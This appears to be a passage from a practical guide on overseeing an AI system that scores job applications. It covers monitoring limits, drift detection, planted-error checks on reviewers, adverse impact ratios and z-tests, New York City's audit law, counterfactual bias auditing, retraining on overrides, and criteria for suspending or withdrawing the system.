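| | Real-time: hiring manager | Systemic: technician | Compliance: compliance officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors | One applicant's audio quality, transcription errors and accent | Benchmarks over time, such as shifts in the ratings of different groups | Problems that the other two report |
| Has to judge | Is the score adequate for this person? | Does the system work properly for groups of people? | Is this a matter of fairness? |

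Suppose the hiring manager sees a score of 48 next to a warning about transcription errors. The manager ignores the score, listens to the recording and reports the case. The technician then compares ratings by applicants' first language and finds that one group's have fallen since the spring. The compliance officer decides this is a fairness problem, stops the module and asks for better transcription.

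In the example, the technician's dashboard highlights benchmarks that are "out of bounds", but nobody has set numerical limits, and all three overseers decide at their own discretion. With 500 applications waiting, a technician can easily find a reason to watch the figures for another week before acting. That delay is harder to justify if the employer agreed on the limits before launch.

### What to log and where to set the limits

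The review screen already stores each file's scores, evidence, overrides and model version. For monitoring, the software should also record the version of the job advertisement, the rule that sent the file to a person, the time the reviewer spent on it, and any later result, such as a performance rating. To compare groups, the employer needs applicants' gender and ethnicity. It should ask for these separately and store them where neither the model nor the reviewers can access them.

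For the technician's job, the employer might start with these limits and adjust them with experience:

| Measure | How often | Limit | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription errors | Every recording | 15% of words | The reviewer listens to the recording |
| Scores of 100 stored applications | Weekly, and after every update | Any total moves by 0.3 | The system owner holds back new results |
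| Share of applicants above the cut-off | Monthly | 10 percentage points from the share at launch | The system owner looks for the cause |
| Disagreement with human scores | 50 files a month | 10 files differ by a point or more | The system owner has another 50 files scored |
| Planted errors caught | 20 a quarter | Fewer than 15 | The reviewers' manager gives them more time or training |
| Wrong rejections in a random sample | Monthly | 5% of the sample | The system owner looks for a common fault |
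| Adverse impact ratio | Monthly, over the past six months | Below 0.8 | The compliance officer investigates |
| Results on the job | Yearly | Higher scores no longer go with better ratings | The expert panel reviews the rubric |

Chance can push any of these figures over its limit. Suppose that at launch the system's total differed from an independent human score by a point or more in 10% of files. A monthly sample of 50 would then contain five such files on average. If the limit were ten, chance alone would cause a false alarm in about one month out of 40. But even if the true rate doubled to 20%, a monthly sample would have only a 56% chance of reaching the limit.

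Lowering the limit to eight files would raise that chance to 81%, but would also cause a false alarm in 12% of months. That false alarm rate is acceptable if the first response is to score another 50 files, but not if it is to stop hiring. An employer can therefore use a sensitive limit to trigger minor checks and require stronger evidence before taking disruptive action.

### Finding drift and its cause

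Drift is a change over time in the inputs, the scores or their relation to real performance. The easiest kind to see is a change in the scores:

| Total score | Applicants at launch | Applicants this month |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.0 | 40% | 30% |
| 3.0 to 3.5 | 30% | 28% |
| 3.6 to 4.1 | 20% | 25% |
| 4.2 or more | 10% | 17% |

Analysts often summarise such a change with the population stability index, which comes from credit scoring:

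index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The four rows add up to 0.08. By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 needs no action. But the share of applicants above the cut-off of 3.6 has risen from 30% to 42%, which means 40% more interviews for the same number of applications. The index uses the same formula for every part of the scale, so an employer should also track the share above the cut-off.

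The scores may have risen because the model changed, because better people applied, or because applicants found a way to score higher without being better. Two comparisons help separate these causes. The system owner rescores the stored applications, whose content never changes, and has experienced technicians score a sample of new applications without seeing the system's scores.

| Stored applications, rescored by the system | New applications, scored by the system | New applications, scored by people | Likely cause |
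|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | Same | The model changed |
| Same | Higher | Higher | Better people applied |
| Same | Higher | Same | The system rewards something people do not, such as CVs polished by a language model |

People's standards can drift too, so the owner should slip a few stored applications into each batch that the technicians score.

None of this shows whether high scorers still do the job better. To find out, the employer has to compare scores with later performance ratings from supervisors who don't know the scores. These ratings take months to arrive and exist only for the people it hired, so they can't serve as an early warning. Monitoring gives results sooner in training, because every learner goes on to another exercise. If learners' scores rise all term with the tutor's prompts but stay flat without them, the course leader has reason to review the tutor long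 before anyone operates on a patient.

### What a low override rate means

Few overrides can mean that the system is good or that reviewers are not paying attention. In this invented comparison, both teams override 2.3% of outputs:

| In 1,000 files | Good system, attentive reviewers | Poor system, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 18 | 20 |
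| Correct outputs overridden | 5 | 3 |
| **Override rate** | **2.3%** | **2.3%** |
| Errors that nobody noticed | 2 | 80 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 20 | 18 | 4 |

The employer could tell which team it has only from the last row, because it knows how many errors it planted but not how many real errors there are. With 20 planted files, the catch rates are rough, plausibly from 68% to 99% for the attentive team and from 6% to 44% for the other, but these ranges don't overlap.

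The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors the system made. If the inattentive reviewers correctly overrode 20 outputs and catch about 20% of errors, the system probably made about 20 ÷ 0.2 = 100 errors. Because the catch rate is uncertain, the true figure could be from about 45 to 350. This assumes that planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones.

Planting errors in live work needs more care than planting them in a test before launch. The files with planted errors should belong to invented applicants, or to past applicants who agreed to this use, and must never take a real person's place on a shortlist. The software has to keep these files out of the hiring statistics and block any letters about them. Reviewers should know that such files exist, but not which ones they are.

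Review time is weaker evidence. A median of 40 seconds for files that take five minutes to read suggests that reviewers are clicking through without reading, but a long review time may only mean that the file was left open. Review time is more informative when combined with a record of which evidence the reviewer opened. Before blaming reviewers, the employer should check its own targets, since a quota of 30 files an hour leaves two minutes for each. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance, that people are poor at long periods of passive monitoring, and that relying on AI may erode the expertise needed to oversee it. A team that caught 18 of 20 planted errors at launch may therefore catch fewer two years later.

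High override rates are just as ambiguous, because the system may be poor or a reviewer may be imposing personal preferences. Breaking overrides down by reviewer, criterion and reason can help distinguish the two. If one reviewer overrides 15% of outputs and colleagues with similar files override 3%, a third person can judge a sample of the disputed files without knowing who decided what. The employer should also compare groups' selection rates before and after review. If women's selection rate is 90% of men's in the system's recommendations but 70% in the final decisions, the reviewers introduced most of the gap.

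### Reading rejected applications again

Reviewers rarely see files that the system rejects with confidence, so the employer has to draw some at random. A simple random sample wastes effort, because most wrong rejections are likely to be near the cut-off. The employer can sample that range more heavily if it corrects for this afterwards:

| Rejected applications | Total | Reread | Would reverse | Estimate for the whole group |
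|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.3 points of the cut-off | 200 | 40 | 6 (15%) | 30 |
| Further below | 700 | 40 | 1 (2.5%) | 17 or 18 |

The estimate is about 48 wrong rejections among 900. Without the correction, applying the overall rate of 7 in 80 to all 900 would give 79. If a sample of n files contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n. After 60 files without errors, that is 5%, or up to 35 of the 700.

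Readers should get the rejected files mixed with accepted ones and without the system's scores, since people who know a file failed may look for reasons to agree. A reversal may still only mean that two readers disagree, so the employer should also give some of these applicants the interview or a work test.

### Comparing selection rates

Suppose the employer shortlists 90 of 300 men (30%) and 42 of 200 women (21%). The adverse impact ratio, the lower selection rate divided by the higher, is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing US guideline, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of adverse impact.

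A gap this large could be chance, so the employer also calculates how far it exceeds the gap that chance usually produces:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the overall selection rate, 132 ÷ 500 = 0.264. This gives z = 0.09 ÷ 0.0402 = 2.24. Analysts usually call a gap statistically significant if z is above 1.96. If men and women had the same underlying chance of selection, a gap at least this large would appear about 2.5% of the time.

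In a small department that shortlists 9 of 30 men and 4 of 20 women, the ratio is even lower, at 0.67, but z is only 0.79. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 43% of the time. The true ratio could plausibly be anything from 0.24, a severe disadvantage for women, to 1.87, an advantage, so the department can't tell from these figures whether it is treating women unfairly.

If the department saw the same numbers every week, z would pass 1.96 after seven weeks. With very large numbers, z can pass 1.96 even when the gap is small. If an employer shortlists 30% of 30,000 men and 29% of 20,000 women, for example, z is 2.40 although the ratio is 0.97. The employer therefore needs the ratio to measure the size of the gap and z to measure the strength of the evidence.

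Pooling data from different jobs can create a gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates that exists in none of the jobs. Suppose one job shortlists half of its applicants and another shortlists a tenth, and each job shortlists men and women at the same rate. If 200 men and 50 women apply for the first job, and 100 men and 150 women for the second, the pooled rates are 37% for men and 20% for women, a ratio of 0.55. The employer should compare men and women within each job and then combine the differences. Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If there is no real difference, the chance that at least one of twelve independent monthly tests shows a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors is 46%.

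The ratio has to cover the whole process as well as each step. Three steps with a ratio of 0.9 each give 0.73 overall, so every step can pass the four-fifths test while the whole process fails it. Since the ratio includes only people who applied, it misses anyone the advertisement discouraged from applying.

The ratio also cannot show whether a gap is justified. A low ratio may come from a criterion the job really requires, and a system with a ratio of 1.00 may still reject the best women and shortlist weaker ones. To check for either, the employer needs the job analysis, its rereading of rejected applications, and later results.

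The guideline may soon lose its official backing. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which several US agencies adopted in 1978. A June 2026 Justice Department opinion found the Guidelines' approach inconsistent with Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed references to them from its rules on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, planned to rescind the Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

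National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains why employers shouldn't stop measuring. Title VII still lets applicants and state agencies challenge a procedure that puts one group at a disadvantage. The employer must then prove that the procedure is related to the job and necessary for the business. Employers would still have to prove this if the Guidelines were rescinded, but they would lose the standard method for doing so. An employer that had discarded its job analysis and selection data would have little evidence to offer in court.

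### Rescoring one decision at a time

A ratio of 0.70 doesn't tell a compliance officer which rejections to reopen. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes a method for finding them. The auditor takes the details that reveal a protected characteristic, such as sex or age, including stand-ins for it, and replaces them with those of the favoured group. Everything else stays the same. The system then scores the application again:

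shift = original score − score with the replaced details

A negative shift means the person's own details lowered the score. The method flags a decision if the replacement changes the outcome. With a cut-off of 3.6, it flags an applicant whose score goes from 3.5 to 3.7 but not one whose score goes from 2.0 to 2.6, although the second shift is three times as large. An earlier version ranked decisions by the share of the score that came from protected details. It was worse than guessing at finding changed decisions because it ignored how close each person was to the cut-off.

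Barach had no access to commercial hiring software and trained simple models on public data instead. The main test used US census records, with an income above $50,000 standing in for "advance". Of 14,653 decisions, 0.9% were rejections that the replacement would have reversed. Reading the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts found 55% of these rejections, whereas choosing files by group membership found 6%.

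That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the rescoring itself defines which rejections count as biased. An employer who skipped the ranking and read every flagged rejection, about 130 files in this case, would by definition find all the biased ones. The test can't show how many flagged rejections were unfair, or how many unfair rejections the method missed.

Some of the published figures also may not fit the method described. If the software had replaced everyone's details with those of the favoured group, men should have gained nothing on average from their own details, but the paper reports that these raised men's scores by 7.49 points. A comparison with an average person would produce a figure like that, but Barach argues against using that baseline. The figures from a second dataset, of criminal risk scores, do fit the method.

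The itemised explanations need similar caution. In the paper's worked example, one person's score rises from 28.1 to 66.3 when the details change, but the three factors listed account for only 21.5 of those 38.2 points. The list is a post hoc explanation from a simpler model fitted to the scores, so the officer should rely on the total shift rather than the breakdown.

Reversing every flagged decision in the census test raised the ratio for women from 0.08 to 0.45, still far below 0.80. Barach attributes the remaining gap to inputs such as education and working hours, which differ between men and women. Whether those inputs are fair depends on what the job requires. The method tests only how a system uses protected details, so judging the other inputs requires a job analysis.

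The paired applications described earlier serve the same purpose for CVs and interviews, where a clue can be anywhere in the text. They are also useful when the adverse impact ratio is based on too few people. The department with 20 female applicants could test several hundred pairs in a day instead of waiting seven weeks.

### New York City's audit law in practice

New York City requires some employers to publish such comparisons. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions needs an independent bias audit every year. The audit reports selection rates and impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool. It also doesn't require a comparison by age, the characteristic at issue in the nationwide claim against Workday.

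Few audits of hiring software have appeared. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every report they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although according to an industry report, more than 98% of these companies used hiring software.

The low number doesn't prove that most companies are breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether their tools do. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* gives this discretion as one reason for the low number. It also reports that many employers don't record applicants' race and gender, which are needed to calculate a ratio.

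Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied mainly on complaints, but rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved. The responsible city agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The agency has since gained money and staff, and in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) WilmerHale expects it to enforce its laws more aggressively in general.

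A yearly audit would be too infrequent for a monitoring loop even if every employer complied. A vendor that releases a new version each month could change the model eleven times between audits. An employer can calculate its own figures every month and use the audit as an outside check on them.

### Testing and recording a change

Suppose the system owner wants to stop the model from giving points for a CV's neat layout and rewrites its instructions for scoring record-keeping. The old and new versions score the same 200 stored applications. Of the 31 applicants whose totals change, seven fall below the cut-off and two rise above it. Two technicians judge those nine files without knowing which version produced which result, and agree with the new version on eight.

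The owner then repeats the tests with paired names and recalculates the adverse impact ratio, because fixing one criterion can affect another. For the next few weeks, the new version scores live applications while decisions still rely on the old one. Gaube and colleagues note a similar precaution in air traffic control, where system changes often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident. An employer can usually wait to switch versions until the gap between two vacancies, which also ensures that the same version scores everyone who applies for one job.

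The change log should let a stranger understand the decision a year later. An entry might read: "Version 14, 3 March. Layout no longer earns points for record-keeping. Reason: 12 overrides in February. Test: 9 of 200 results changed; technicians agreed with 8. Approved by the system owner and the compliance officer. Return to version 13 if more than 10 of 50 files differ from human scores." If the owner tunes every new version on the same 200 applications, the model may end up working well only on those, so the owner should keep some of them unused until the final test.

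### Retraining on overrides

Overrides are a convenient source of training data because each one pairs an application with a person's correction, but a model trained on them also learns the reviewers' preferences. Suppose reviewers tend to raise men's totals by 0.1 points on average and leave women's unchanged. After retraining, the model's scores include the 0.1-point gap before any reviewer changes them. If reviewers start from those scores and again add 0.1 for men, the gap grows to 0.2, and after the third round to 0.3, which is enough to decide many borderline cases.

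The gap grows because each correction starts from a score that already includes the previous correction. Reviewers who score an application before seeing the system's result don't add their preference to the model's. Their judgements may still be biased, but retraining on them doesn't increase the bias each time.

Accepted outputs are riskier to use as training data than overrides. In the comparison above, the inattentive team corrected 20 errors and accepted 80. A developer who treats every accepted output as correct would train the model on four wrong answers for each correction, and the model would then assign higher confidence to its mistakes.

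An employer that wants to learn from overrides can take several precautions:

- Use only scores that a second person has confirmed without seeing the first one or the applicant's name.
- Include a random sample of files scored in the same way, because overrides come only from files that somebody reviewed and disagreed about.
- Train on criterion scores with marked evidence, and leave out final decisions and overrides based on something "not in the file".
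- Compare how often reviewers raise and lower scores for each group when the evidence is similar.
- Judge the new model on a set of applications that an expert panel scored and that nobody used for training.

Second readers can share the first reader's prejudice, so the paired tests are still necessary. Using features taken from a rubric reduces the risk further. In the admissions study, biased labels did little harm once the inputs revealed little about gender. If the reason given for most overrides is "the criterion does not fit this job", the panel should change the rubric instead of retraining the model.

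### When to correct, retrain, suspend or withdraw

| Response | When it is enough or necessary | What the employer also does |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a result | The cause is particular to one file, such as a wrong date | Searches the batch for the same fault |
| Repair or retrain | The fault recurs, its cause is known, and reviewers can work around it in the meantime | Tests the new version and rescores open applications |
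| Suspend | Wrong rejections may be going out and the cause is unknown, or reviewers can't reliably catch the fault | Holds back rejections and has people judge the files |
| Withdraw | Repairs have failed, the score does not measure the construct, or nobody is able to oversee the system | Reopens past decisions and keeps the records |

How strong the evidence must be depends on how easily the employer can undo the harm. A ratio of 0.67 from 50 applicants is a reason to investigate at once, but not to suspend the system. If a paired test then shows that changing a name changes many results, the employer should suspend it immediately, even though z is only 0.79. In training, where an instructor watches the next attempt, the same doubt might justify switching off only one prompt.

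A suspension can be partial. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, a committee limits an AI tool for reading scans to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead suspends it for the conditions affected. Likewise, an employer could stop using AI to score poor-quality recordings but keep using it for the others, as long as people assess the excluded applicants equally well.

Stopping the system is realistic only if something can take its place. Air traffic controllers have basic backup systems with just enough functions to land every aircraft safely. An employer's backup is to have people read every application. Unless the employer has set aside time for this or can postpone the deadline, whoever has the authority to stop the system will be under pressure to keep it running. The manager who needs the vacancy filled should not be the one who approves the restart.

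The employer should set criteria for withdrawing the system in advance, because an organisation that has paid for a system will be tempted to try one more repair. For example, it could withdraw the system if the same fault returns after two repairs, if reviewers working without the system make equally good decisions at an acceptable cost, or if the vendor refuses the access needed to test it. The purchase contract should let the employer end the agreement on these grounds and take its records with it.

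Switching the system off does not help the people it has already rejected, so the employer should use the logs to find everyone whose result the fault could have changed. It should then have people judge those applications again and offer an interview for the next suitable vacancy to anyone who should have had one.
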